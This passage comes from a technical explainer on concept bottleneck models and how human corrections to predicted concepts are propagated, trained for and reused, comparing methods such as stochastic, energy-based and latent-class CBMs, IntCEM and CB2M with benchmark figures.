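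Its main drawback is that it is slow, because the model has to sample the concepts one after another. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found that its predictions on the CUB test set were 15 times slower than a plain CBM's.

### A small network that revises the other concepts

Singhi and colleagues leave the CBM as it is and add a small network, the realignment module, between the concepts and f. After each correction, the process runs as follows:

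1. The person's values replace g's predictions for the corrected concepts.
2. The module takes the full list and outputs a revised value for every concept.
3. The person's values go back in, so that the module can't overwrite them.
4. f computes the label from the revised list, and the selection policy uses the same list to choose the next question.

To train the module, Singhi and colleagues simulate whole sequences of corrections on the training images. At each step they penalise the difference between the module's output and the true concepts. This training needs no labels beyond those used to train the CBM, and the CBM can stay frozen.

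The table shows how many oracle corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed, with the most uncertain concepts corrected first. Each correction covers a concept group on CUB and a single concept on AwA2, the animal dataset.

| Goal | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| AwA2, concept loss cut to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |
| CUB, species accuracy of 93.9% | about 24 | about 16 |
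| AwA2, label accuracy of 98% | 19 | 12 |

The module improves concept predictions more than label predictions. On CUB, species accuracy averaged over the whole curve rose by slightly less than two points, partly because both curves are close to their ceiling for much of their length. The gains were smallest on CelebA, where the model has only eight concepts and stays below 38% accuracy even when all of them are correct. IntCEM, an embedding model that already receives corrections during training, also improved with the module, though its concept predictions improved more than its label predictions.

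Part of the benefit comes from asking better questions. If confirming a black crown also settles the prediction about the throat, the policy can ask about another concept instead. Singhi and colleagues tested this by giving f the revised concepts while the policy kept using g's original predictions. The module still helped, but much less than when the policy used the revised values too.

The module also adapts to the order of corrections it was trained on. When the oracle corrected concepts in random order, a module trained on random orders clearly beat one trained with the uncertainty policy. A real user who ignores the suggested question and fixes whatever looks wrong would create a similar mismatch between training and use. A recurrent network that tracked the full history of corrections performed little better than a simple one that received only the current list.

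### Scoring whole combinations

The energy-based CBM of Xu and colleagues doesn't predict concepts in sequence or revise them afterwards. It scores complete combinations of image x, concepts c and label y. The score is called an energy, and a lower energy means that the parts fit together better:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

A neural network computes each term. The first measures how well the label fits the image, the second how well each concept fits the image, and the third how well the concepts fit the label and one another. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. It starts with values between 0 and 1, adjusts them by gradient descent, and rounds them at the end. When a person corrects some of the concepts, the model holds those values fixed and searches over the label and the remaining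 concepts. If a person confirms a black crown, combinations with a white throat will have higher energy if the third term's network has learned that the two rarely occur together.

This produced much more consistent concept lists. On CUB, 71.3% of photographs had every concept right before any correction, compared with 39.6% for a concept embedding model, although accuracy per concept was only slightly higher (97.3% against 96.5%). The remaining errors must therefore be concentrated in fewer photographs, with about ten in each photograph that has any. Errors in a consistent list can be harder for a person to notice, because a complete and consistent description of the wrong species has no odd detail, such as a white throat on an otherwise black bird, to suggest that g has made a mistake.

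The energy-based model's concepts stayed more accurate than those of other models however many the oracle corrected. But Xu and colleagues report that its labels were less accurate after corrections than those of a plain CBM and an embedding model trained with random corrections. They explain that the other models have a strict bottleneck, so a few correct concepts can change the label. In the energy-based model, the term E_class connects the image to the label directly, so misleading evidence in the image can still affect the label after a correction, as in Koh and colleagues' design where f receives both the image and the concepts.

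Park reran the energy-based model in November 2026 with the official code and got even worse results. On CIFAR-100 the normalised area under its intervention curve was 33.3%, although its accuracy before any intervention was 37.6%, so correcting concepts to their true values must have lowered accuracy on average. Updating the other concepts therefore helps little if the label doesn't depend on them strongly enough.

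### A Gaussian over the concept scores

The stochastic CBM treats the raw scores of all concepts as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that represents the relations between concepts. If the covariance of two scores is positive, they tend to be high together, and if it is negative, one tends to be high when the other is low. The model turns the scores into probabilities, draws hard concepts from them and averages f's predictions over many draws.

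Vandenhirtz and colleagues built two versions, one of which learns a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which a person can inspect. The other predicts a separate matrix for each image. The separate matrices gave better results on photographs, while the single matrix was slightly better on artificial data in which the relations between concepts never changed. A penalty during training discourages direct links between concepts unless the data support them.

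A correction is a 0 or a 1, but the normal distribution describes scores, so the model first has to convert the correction to a score. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule could produce a score lower than the one g had already given, so confirming that a concept is present would push all the related concepts the wrong way. An extremely high score would avoid this but shift the other concepts so far that the evidence in the image no longer mattered.

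The stochastic CBM therefore looks for the scores η′ under which the person's answers are most probable, with two restrictions. Each score must move in the direction of the answer, and together they must stay within the 99% confidence region around the predicted scores. The other concepts, R, then follow from the corrected ones, S, by the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution:

new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

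How far an uncorrected score moves thus depends on how far the corrected score moved and how strongly the two scores are related. The covariance of the remaining scores also shrinks, because the correction adds information about them. For the corrected concepts, f receives the person's 0 or 1.

In an invented example, the score for "black crown" has a mean of −0.4 and the score for "white throat" has a mean of 1. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8. The 99% region for a single concept extends 2.58 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so marking the black crown as present raises its score from −0.4 to 2.18. The mean for the white throat then falls to 1 − 0.8 × 2.58 = −1.06, and its probability drops from 70% to 27%.

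In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments, modelling these relations did not reduce accuracy before corrections. On CUB, the version with separate matrices predicted species with 69.9% accuracy, against 67.7% for a hard CBM. When the oracle corrected the most uncertain concepts first, its accuracy also rose faster than the other models', especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or overtook it only after the oracle had corrected nearly all the concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to independent training, which the chain's slow sampling required and which prepares f for true concept values.

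### Why the stochastic model can overreact

Park found that the stochastic CBM's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Park attributes the drop to the step that turns an answer into a score. When the model is very uncertain about a concept, the score can change a lot and can shift other concepts in the wrong direction.

The crown example supports this explanation. The answer "present" establishes only that the crown is black, which is compatible with many scores, most of them well below 2.18. Averaging over all the compatible scores, as probability theory requires, would lower the chance of a white throat from 70% to only about 63%, whereas the stochastic CBM lowers it to 27%. A single correction also moves the score by the same 2.58 standard deviations when the model was already almost certain that the crown was black. Such a correction should barely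 affect the throat prediction, but under this rule it affects it as much as an unexpected answer would.

The exact calculation requires an integral with no closed form, so the model uses a shortcut. The size of the matrix is also a problem. With 900 concepts, the concept layer needs 104 million parameters to predict a matrix for each image, compared with 231,000 for a hard CBM.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the covariance matrix to an already trained CBM. The existing concept predictor supplies the means, so only the part that predicts the covariance needs training. In the tests, all on CUB, this took about 12 minutes, against more than two hours for a stochastic CBM trained from scratch. The area under the curve rose from 95.5% for the plain CBM to 96.8%, about the same as for the fully trained stochastic model (96.7%). However, the post-hoc model was less accurate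 after a few corrections, when propagation matters most. The paper also describes a variant trained with corrections, which reached 97.0% but lost the time saving because it took nearly four hours to train.

With this design, users can switch the new part off and get exactly the predictions of the original CBM. This could be useful in a hospital if a regulator has approved the original model and any retraining would require a new approval.

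### An exact update with latent classes

Park's latent-class CBM replaces the normal distribution with a list of typical concept combinations. Each combination is a latent class, such as "black all over" or "white body with a dark back". The model learns these unnamed classes from the concept labels. Several species can share a class, so the classes differ from the labels that f predicts.

Park explains the idea with earrings and necklaces. In an invented example, three out of four people who wear earrings also wear a necklace, but only one in four people without earrings does. The two are related because both are common among people who have dressed up, not because one causes the other. Among people who have dressed up, knowing whether someone wears earrings doesn't help predict whether they wear a necklace. The model assumes that all relations between concepts work like this. Concepts are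 independent within a latent class, and they are related overall only because the class is uncertain.

For an image x, the model predicts a probability π_k for each latent class k, and a probability p_kj that concept j is present if the image belongs to that class. When a person supplies some concept values, Bayes' rule gives the new class probabilities:

new π_k ∝ π_k × (probability of the person's answers in class k)

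The probability of any other concept j is then the sum, over all classes k, of the new π_k × p_kj. Computing it requires no search or substitute score.

Take two equally likely classes, A and B, and two concepts, black crown and black throat. Each concept is present with a probability of 0.9 in class A and 0.1 in class B. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If a user confirms the black crown:

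- Class A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and class B a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives new class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.
- The probability of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the user mistakenly answers "absent", the class probabilities swap and the probability of a black throat falls to 0.18. The wrong answer thus worsens the prediction for a concept the user didn't change, which can't happen in a standard CBM.

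The size of the update depends on what the model has already inferred from the image. If the model gives class B a probability of 99%, confirming the black crown raises the probability of class A only from 1% to about 8%, and that of a black throat from 11% to 17%. Unlike the stochastic CBM, the latent-class model barely changes its predictions when an answer adds little information.

### How large the gains are

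The most recent comparison is also Park's. On CUB, five corrections raised the latent-class model's accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, while the stochastic CBM reached 87.5% and the hard CBM 76.8%. The next table gives the normalised area under the curve when an oracle corrects the most uncertain concepts first. The stochastic CBM is the version with a separate covariance matrix for each image.

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (first 100 corrections) |
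|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, no propagation | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Energy-based CBM | 86.3% | 75.3% | 33.3% |
| Stochastic CBM | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent-class CBM | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

Park, who developed the latent-class model, ran all of these comparisons. In the papers on the earlier methods, the developers also trained the rival methods themselves, and a new method often looks best in its developer's tests. Energy-based CBMs, for example, were ahead on concepts in their own paper but came last on the area under the curve in Park's.

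The latent-class model's training includes an extra term that teaches f to predict the label from true concepts, which the other models in Park's main comparison lacked. When Park added this term to the stochastic CBM on CIFAR-10, that model's area rose to 84.0%, cutting the latent-class model's lead from 1.5 points to half a point. When neither model had the term, the stochastic CBM was slightly ahead, by 83.0% to 82.7%. On this dataset, most of the exact update's apparent advantage therefore comes from the extra training of f, not from propagation. Park reports this check only for CIFAR-10.

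Varying the number of latent classes isolates propagation more directly, because with a single class all concepts are independent and corrections don't spread. On CIFAR-10, going from one class to 200 raised the area from 83.0% to 84.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 892 concepts, it rose from 44.8% to 51.2%, and most of that gain came with the first 50 classes. Propagation seems to help more when the concept list is long, which makes sense because a person can then check only a small part of it.

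Latent classes can also supply the probabilities in a concept embedding model. This raised the area from 87.5% to 99.3% on CUB and from 79.1% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10. But the ordinary embedding model in this test had received no corrections during training, so it was a weaker baseline than IntCEM would have been.

Revealing ten concepts for each of 512 images took 1 to 3 milliseconds with the latent-class model and about a second with the stochastic CBM. Someone correcting a single x-ray would hardly notice either delay, but the difference matters more for selection policies that try out many possible answers before choosing a question.

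### Why CUB flatters propagation

Majority voting gives every image of a species the same concept values, so CUB contains only 200 combinations, one for each species. A model that has learned these combinations can use a few concept values from a person to identify the right one and fill in the rest. Park allowed up to 200 latent classes, enough for one per species.

Based on Park's figures, the model appears to do something close to this. On CUB, the latent-class model typically gives the complete recorded list of 112 values a probability of about 30% from the image alone. The hard CBM, which multiplies 112 separate probabilities, gives it about 6 in 100 million. The classes don't match the species exactly, though. One groups Brewer's blackbirds with rusty blackbirds, crows and other uniformly black birds, which have nearly the same values for the 112 concepts.

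Without majority voting, learning that a bird has a black crown should be less useful for predicting the features of its throat. The CIFAR datasets are a better guide to the gains in that case because CLIP labelled each image separately. Those gains are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the latent-class model and the hard CBM after five corrections on CUB.

### When the learned relations are false

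The main objection to propagation is that concepts that occur together in the training data may not occur together in the case at hand. Suppose a model is trained on x-rays from a hospital where fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart usually occur together because many patients have heart failure. A radiologist at a trauma centre then confirms fluid in a patient injured in a car crash. The model raises its estimated probability of an enlarged heart, although the injury explains the fluid and the heart is normal.

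In the two-class example, confirming the black crown raises the probability of a black throat from 50% to 82%. In the remaining 18% of cases the throat is not black, so an accurate correction to the crown has made the throat prediction worse. The user can fix this by entering the throat's true value, which also brings the two classes back to 50% each. But then the update has saved no work on that bird, and a user who doesn't notice the changed throat prediction will leave the new error in place.

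Propagation is worthwhile for the population the model was trained on, because the update points the right way in 82% of cases. For a new population, its value depends on how much the relation has weakened. One way to judge this is the logarithmic score, which penalises a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to the true outcome. By this measure, 82% is a better prediction than 50% as long as at least 67% of black-crowned birds in the new population have black throats. If half of them do, propagation makes the predictions worse on average, and if fewer than half do, the update usually points the wrong way.

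Clear evidence in the image can limit the damage from a false relation, because the latent-class model bases each concept's probability on both the image and the class. If the throat is plainly visible and not black, the probability of a black throat might be 14% in class A and 0.2% in class B. Confirming the black crown would then raise the overall probability of a black throat only from 7% to 13%. False relations therefore do most harm where the image is unclear, which is also where people are most likely to make corrections.

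A standard CBM also depends on learned relations, so it can misclassify a black tern with white underparts. Propagation can make this problem worse, because a user who correctly enters "white" for the underparts may also lower the model's estimates for the bird's black crown and throat.

The experiments described so far give little evidence of how large this problem is, because nearly all of them use training and test examples from the same population. Xu and colleagues did test the energy-based model on the changed backgrounds of TravelingBirds, where it identified the species correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the best CBM in Koh and colleagues' paper. But they didn't correct any concepts in this test. The birds also kept their usual colours and shapes, so the relations between concepts still held.

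One of Park's tests comes closer, because the model had to learn the relations from very little data. Park kept each CIFAR-10 concept label with a probability of 3% and had an oracle correct concepts in random order. The latent-class model started ahead of a hard CBM (87.9% against 87.4%) but was behind after 50 corrections (87.5% against 88.5%). With all the labels available, it was still ahead after 50 corrections (89.9% against 89.3%). Badly learned relations are a plausible cause of the reversal, although the two label predictors may also have learned differently from so few labels.

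On CUB, by contrast, the latent-class model still had the largest area under the curve when Park removed 70% of the concept labels, at 97.1% against 94.8% for the hard CBM. The relations between CUB's concepts are so regular that the remaining 30% of the labels is enough to learn them.

Some relations between concepts hold in every population. No animal has both fur and scales as its main covering, whereas the link between heart size and fluid depends on who the patients are. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes CREAM, a model in which people specify the relations in advance as a graph. The network can pass information only between concepts that the graph connects, and it uses a softmax for concepts that exclude one another. A correction can then spread along the specified links without affecting unrelated concepts. This requires the network to calculate backwards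 from a corrected concept to the corresponding internal value, which restricts its design.

An expert-drawn graph excludes accidental correlations, but also useful ones that nobody thought to include. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that learned relations can be adjusted too, by editing the stochastic CBM's covariance matrix, though they leave this for future work. A trauma centre could in principle weaken the link between fluid and heart size and keep the rest. Its staff would first have to know which links no longer hold, and with 112 concepts there are 6,216 pairs to consider.

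## Training a model to make use of corrections

Propagation changes which concept values reach the label predictor f after a correction, but what f does with them depends on its training. Receptiveness is how much a model's label accuracy improves when someone supplies true concept values. Neither a model's accuracy before corrections nor its concept accuracy predicts its receptiveness. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two joint CBMs on their task involving sums of twelve handwritten digits. The models had similar concept accuracy, at 89.7% and 89.2%, where 50% is chance. Before corrections, the model that passes raw scores to f had a label accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 79.3% for the one that passes probabilities. After an oracle corrected every digit, label accuracy fell to 81.9% for the raw-score model and rose to 94.8% for the probability model.

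Koh and colleagues left open what makes corrections effective. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not reward a model for using them well. In joint and sequential training, f never receives a corrected value, so it is not penalized for responding badly to one. Independent training gives f true values, but only as complete lists, never the partly corrected list that a person produces after two or three answers. This may be why the independently trained model on the digit task got worse before it improved.

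### Random corrections during training

RandInt, introduced with concept embedding models in 2022, is the simplest remedy. During training, it replaces each predicted concept with its true value at a fixed probability, usually 25%, and f predicts the label from the resulting mix of true and predicted values. In an embedding model, this also trains the concept vectors, because v⁺ or v⁻ then has to be useful alone, not just when blended with the other.

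*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses RandInt to train models that divide concepts into sub-concepts. RandInt adds less to models already trained on true concepts in some other way. In the MixCEM paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that it generally helped MixCEM use corrections on ordinary images, but much less than it had helped the original embedding models. They attribute the smaller benefit to the loss term that already trains MixCEM's label predictor on vectors selected by the true concepts.

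The IntCEM paper criticises RandInt for penalising a wrong label equally whether the model has received two corrections or twenty, so training does not push the model to be more accurate when it has more corrections. It also criticises RandInt for treating every concept as equally likely to be corrected, although a sensible selection policy would choose some concepts far more often than others.

When the concept list is long, RandInt also rarely trains the label predictor on small numbers of corrections. With 112 concepts and a probability of 25%, it corrects 28 concepts on average and rarely fewer than 18. The label predictor is therefore almost never trained on one, two or five corrections, about as many as a busy person would make. The variant in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a fixed number of corrections instead. For each example, it draws several random sets of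 that size and averages their losses, which makes training steadier. It trains only the part that spreads a correction to other concepts and leaves f frozen, which may be one reason it added just 0.2 points to the area under the curve.

### IntCEM step by step

IntCEM is a concept embedding model with an extra network, the policy ψ, that learns which concept to ask about. Each training step simulates a session with a person:

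1. The procedure draws a starting set of corrections, including each concept group with a probability of 25%. It also draws a number T of further corrections, between 1 and a maximum that grows from 2 to 6 during training.
2. The policy ψ receives the current concept vectors and a record of what has already been corrected, and gives each remaining concept a probability. The procedure draws one, sets it to its true value, and repeats this until it has made T corrections.
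3. At every step, the procedure also works out what the Skyline policy would have chosen, which is possible because the right label is known during training.
4. The label predictor f makes two predictions, one from the starting set of corrections and one from the final set.

The training loss has three terms:

loss = λ_roll × L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept × L_concept

Each uses the cross-entropy, CE, which is −ln of the probability given to the right answer. The rollout loss, L_roll, averages this over the T steps, counting the Skyline's choice as the right answer, so ψ learns to imitate the Skyline without needing the label. The concept loss, L_concept, is the usual one and keeps the concept probabilities close to the true values. The prediction loss combines the two label predictions:

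L_pred = [CE(start) + γ^T × CE(end)] / (1 + γ^T)

A γ above 1 penalizes mistakes more heavily the more corrections the model has received. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use γ = 1.1, which gives the final prediction 52% of the weight after one correction and 64% after six.

The policy should also learn from L_pred, since a good question is one that leads to a better final prediction. The obstacle is that drawing a concept is an all-or-nothing choice. A slight change in ψ's weights usually leaves the chosen concept the same, and occasionally switches it to another one, so there is no gradient to show which way to adjust the weights. The correction itself causes no difficulty, because the new value can be written as

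μ × true value + (1 − μ) × predicted value

where μ is 1 for a corrected concept and 0 otherwise. This formula also works for values of μ in between, so it has a gradient. For the draw, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a standard substitute called Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to ψ's log-probabilities and puts the result through a softmax. The model uses the concept with the highest value as its choice, but calculates the gradient as if the choice had been the smooth softmax output. The error in the final label can then flow back through the whole sequence of corrections into ψ.

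### What the training achieved

The experiments cover five image tasks. Two use the digit sums, with all twelve digits or only eight as concepts. Two use CUB, with 112 or 22 concepts. In the last, the label is one of the 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no attributes of a celebrity's face, and only six of those attributes are concepts. The baseline is a concept embedding model (CEM) with the same architecture, trained with RandInt.

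The table shows label scores after an oracle corrects a quarter of the concept groups and after it corrects all of them. In the "chosen" column, the CooP policy picks the groups for the CEM and the learned policy ψ picks them for IntCEM.

| Task | Model | No corrections | Quarter, random | Quarter, chosen | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 12 digits | CEM | 90.1% | 91.7% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
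| | IntCEM | 92.1% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Digit sums, 8 digits | CEM | 86.6% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 91.5% |
| | IntCEM | 89.4% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | CEM | 79.0% | 84.1% | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| | IntCEM | 78.0% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| CelebA | CEM | 31.0% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 48.1% |
| | IntCEM | 38.1% | 42.3% | 47.6% | 70.0% |

CUB gives the clearest evidence that IntCEM is more receptive to corrections than the CEM, because IntCEM starts a point less accurate. Correcting a quarter of the groups in random order adds about 10 points to IntCEM's accuracy and 5 to the CEM's. On the 22-concept version, the two models had differed little with a quarter of the groups corrected at random, but the learned policy brought IntCEM to 81.7%, against 80.8% for the CEM with CooP.

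Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report that IntCEM with random questions can overtake the older model with the Skyline's questions, even though the Skyline has access to the right label. On CelebA, IntCEM is ahead by the time half of the concepts are correct (52.0% against 48.6%). On the full CUB, it is behind at the halfway point (96.1% against 96.9%) and ahead at three quarters (99.0% against 97.0%). The order of questions stops mattering once every concept is correct, so a model with a higher final accuracy will eventually overtake. The result shows that better questions can't make up for a label predictor that uses the answers poorly, but it doesn't make random questions a good choice for someone with time for only a few.

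The learned policy ψ chooses well on CUB and takes about 40% less computing time there than CooP. It chose less well than CooP on CelebA, where IntCEM reached 47.6% when ψ chose a quarter of the concepts and 50.7% when CooP did, although the paper describes ψ's choices as at least as good as CooP's. Learning the policy alongside the rest of the model seems to matter, because a separate network trained to imitate the Skyline after IntCEM was finished did no better on CUB than random selection, with 88.4% at a quarter of the groups.

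### Which part of the training helps

To test whether the policy also makes the model more receptive to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a version of IntCEM without ψ, using random sequences of corrections. They then corrected both versions in random order. With a quarter of the concepts corrected on CelebA, the full model reached 42.3% and the version without ψ reached 33.5%. They conclude that training with the policy gives a significant boost. But on the other four tasks, the two versions differed by at most about half a point. With a quarter of the groups corrected on CUB, both scored 88.5%.

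The growing penalty isn't essential either. On CUB, the results hardly changed for values of γ between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5 the penalty shrinks with each correction, and after six corrections the final prediction carries less than 2% of the weight. IntCEM also overtook the CEM within five corrections when λ_roll was zero, which meant ψ was not trained to imitate the Skyline. Most of the gain on CUB must therefore come from something simpler. It may come from training f on two stages of correction for every example, but no experiment in the paper isolates this.

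The embedding design seems to be necessary. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied the same losses to joint CBMs on the 22-concept CUB, the version that passes probabilities did not improve and could get worse. The version that passes raw scores improved after many corrections, but its results varied a lot between runs, and with few or no corrections it was much less accurate than IntCEM. When a correction overwrites a single number with a constant, the label loss can no longer adjust the concept predictor through that number. In an embedding model, training can still improve the vector that the correction selects, and some of IntCEM's gain probably comes from leaked information in that vector.

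### The price

On CUB, IntCEM took 65 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 41 for the CEM, and needed 224 passes on average, compared with 174. Training therefore took about four hours instead of two, though the number of passes varied widely between runs. A hospital would spend the extra training time only once, while a faster policy saves a little time on every case.

Tuning λ_roll requires extra training runs, because its best value differs between tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 5 on each task, and chose 5 for CelebA and 1 for the others. A large λ_roll can make the concepts less accurate. On CUB, the concept score was 94.5% for the CEM, 93.4% for IntCEM with λ_roll at 0.1, and 89.6% with λ_roll at 5. The researchers suggest that a model's own mistakes matter less when corrections will be available. On CelebA, however, the largest λ_roll gave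 the most accurate concepts.

Lower concept accuracy matters most to people who read the concepts without correcting them. Someone who checks three findings on an x-ray still sees the model's predictions for the rest. IntCEM's training also assumes that every correction is true, so the model responds strongly to false ones too.

### Training the label predictor on true concepts

A cheaper approach needs no policy and no simulated sessions. It is the extra term in the loss of Park's latent-class model, which trains f on the complete list of true concepts:

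loss = label loss + λ × concept loss + α × [−ln p(label | true concepts)]

This is close to independent training, except that f also learns from predicted concepts. It requires one extra run of a small network per example.

On CIFAR-10, the extra term raised the area under a hard CBM's intervention curve from 81.9% to 82.9% and left its accuracy before corrections almost unchanged, at about 69%. Setting the term's weight, α, to 0.3 raised the latent-class model's area from 82.8% to 84.2%, and increasing α to 3 added only another 0.4 points. The model's confidence became less reliable as α grew, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 5.3 to 7.2 points.

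Nobody has compared this term with IntCEM's training on the same model and data. The term's clearest limitation is that it covers only the last point of the curve, where every concept is correct. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that a loss of this kind in hybrid models reduced the harm from correcting every concept, but did not reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. They also prove that a model can nearly satisfy both conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, and its squared error can still rise by any amount when a person corrects a concept.

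### Does less harm mean better use of corrections?

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any rise in the label loss as the model receives true concepts one at a time. They report that when this loss is combined with the loss for fully corrected concepts, partial corrections do harm much less often, and label and concept accuracy before correction change little.

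Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, question whether such models use corrections any better. They separate the effect of corrections into two parts:

loss after correction = starting loss + harm − useful gain

Harm is the average increase in the loss, counting a decrease as zero, and useful gain is the average of the decreases. A model can reduce harm by responding less to all corrections, but this also reduces the useful gain. It can also reduce harm by starting from worse predictions, which have less room to get worse.

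Lai and colleagues reproduced the monotonic loss on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. This penalty reduced the share of correction orders that did harm at some point by 39.5 percentage points, much as Verghese and colleagues had reported, but the label loss was higher in all 80 sets before, during and after correction. In a separate test with identical starting predictions, the penalised model kept only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain. Lai and colleagues matched its largest average harm by multiplying all the responses of an unpenalised model by a constant, typically 0.13, and the scaled model had the lower loss.

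A likely reason is that the penalty applies to each example separately. To avoid raising the loss for atypical birds, such as the white-bellied black terns, a model has to rely less on a concept that helps identify most other birds. After training, 83% of the remaining penalty came from corrections that lowered the loss on average.

*TRACE*, the brain-tumour model, corrects random concepts during training and penalises the difference between the predictions with and without the corrections. Removing this part of the training hurt performance more than removing any other component. But the method may carry a similar risk, because a model can also keep this penalty low by barely changing its prediction when a clinician corrects it.

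Lai and colleagues then compared IntCEM with a CEM trained with RandInt, using breast ultrasound images with six groups of expert-labelled concepts. IntCEM's label loss after corrections was much lower, by 0.31, but it was already 0.30 lower before any correction. To compare only the models' responses to corrections, they added each model's changes to the same starting predictions and scaled them to do equal harm on the data used for fitting. Each model's responses were better than the other's when added to its own starting predictions. On CUB, with a fixed image network and 50 concepts, IntCEM had a slightly higher loss than the CEM both before and after partial corrections.

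This doesn't overturn the 2023 result on CUB, where IntCEM started a point behind and still gained twice as much from the same corrections. The new tests measure loss instead of accuracy, and the scaling removes any advantage that comes from responding more strongly, which may be what IntCEM's training provides. But the objection applies to CelebA. IntCEM led by 9 points there after a quarter of the concepts had been corrected in random order, but it had already led by 7 at the start.

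## Reusing a correction on later inputs

An ordinary intervention affects only one input, even if the correction propagates to that input's other concepts. Reuse applies the correction to later inputs, either by storing it for similar cases or by permanently changing the model. This can save people a lot of repetitive work, but it also changes predictions for inputs that nobody has checked.

### A memory of past mistakes

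*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds two memories to a trained CBM to form a concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M), leaving g and f unchanged. The mistake memory stores an encoding of each input that a person has corrected. This encoding is the list of numbers that enters the last layer of g, just before g predicts the concepts. The intervention memory stores the values the person supplied and links them to that encoding.

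For each new input, the model takes these steps:

1. It computes the encoding and finds the nearest one in the mistake memory, measured by straight-line distance.
2. If the distance is within a fixed limit, it replaces g's predictions with the stored values.
3. If no stored encoding is that close, it keeps g's predictions.
4. The label predictor f computes the label as usual.

Suppose the limit is 3.5 and a user has corrected the throat color of the shadowed sparrow. If a new photograph's encoding is at a distance of 2, the model sets the throat to white without further human input. At a distance of 5, it does not change the prediction.

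A larger limit means more reuse but also more mistaken reuse. To set it, Steinmann and colleagues fill the memory with the model's mistakes on a validation set, together with the true concept values. They then look for the largest limit at which reuse doesn't lower label accuracy on the training set.

The mistake memory can also work alone, before anyone has supplied a correction. It stores the encodings of validation images for which the model predicted the wrong label and too many wrong concepts. If a new image's encoding is close enough to a set number of these, between one and five in the experiments, the model flags its predicted concepts for a person to check.

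### What the memory achieved

Steinmann and colleagues used an oracle for the corrections. They tested reuse on four kinds of new input:

- *Altered birds.* The memory held corrections for CUB test photographs, and the new inputs were copies of the same photographs with changed colours, blur, blacked-out areas or noise.
- *Rare nines.* The concepts are the ten handwritten digits, and the label is whether the digit is odd or even. The training data had lost 95% of its nines.
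- *Coloured digits.* Each digit always had the same colour in training but a random colour in testing.
- *House numbers.* A model trained on handwritten digits had to read digits from photographs of houses.

The table compares the label accuracy of the plain CBM, a CBM fine-tuned on the data the stored corrections came from, and CB2M. The last column gives the average number of test images that received a stored correction.

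| New inputs | Plain CBM | Fine-tuned CBM | CB2M | Images with a reused correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 289 |
| Rare nines | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 416 |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% | 913 |
| House numbers | 51.0% | not reported | 57.3% | 7,809 |

Reuse helped a lot on the few images it reached, raising accuracy on those images from 5.0% to 88.7% in the test with altered birds. But the model reused no corrections for 87% of the birds it had misclassified, 64% of the misclassified images in the test with rare nines, and 73% in the test with coloured digits. The paper also reports that concept accuracy on the birds rose from 94.7% to 98.7%, which doesn't fit the other figures, because correcting 289 of about 5,800 photographs could have added only about 0.6 points.

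The bird test is also unusually easy because every new photograph is a copy of one in the test set that the corrections came from. The nearest stored mistake may well come from the same picture, in which case the stored values are certain to be right. In practice, a birdwatcher would need the correction to work on a different bird.

Steinmann and colleagues say the digit results generalise from few corrections, but they don't report how many the memory held. The corrections for the coloured digits came from 1,000 images, so at the model's usual error rate there were about 300. The same calculation gives about 1,000 corrections for the rare nines, more than the 416 test images that benefited. Still, a quarter of the stored corrections was enough to improve accuracy on both digit tasks.

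Fine-tuning did better than the memory on the birds and far better on the coloured digits. Steinmann and colleagues see the two as complementary. The memory needs no further training, and a user can read its entries and delete one that turns out to be wrong, whereas removing a single bad correction from a fine-tuned network is much harder.

When the memory was used only to flag mistakes for correction, it did about as well on CUB as a simple rule that flags low-confidence labels. Correcting the flagged birds with an oracle achieved 75.5% of the largest possible accuracy gain, compared with 70.1% for the confidence rule and 34.3% for random flagging. The memory had a clearer advantage on the coloured digits, where it scored a random mistake above a random correct prediction 83.4% of the time, against 65.7% for the confidence rule. The memory doesn't rely on the model's confidence, which can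 be high even when colour leads the model to the wrong label.

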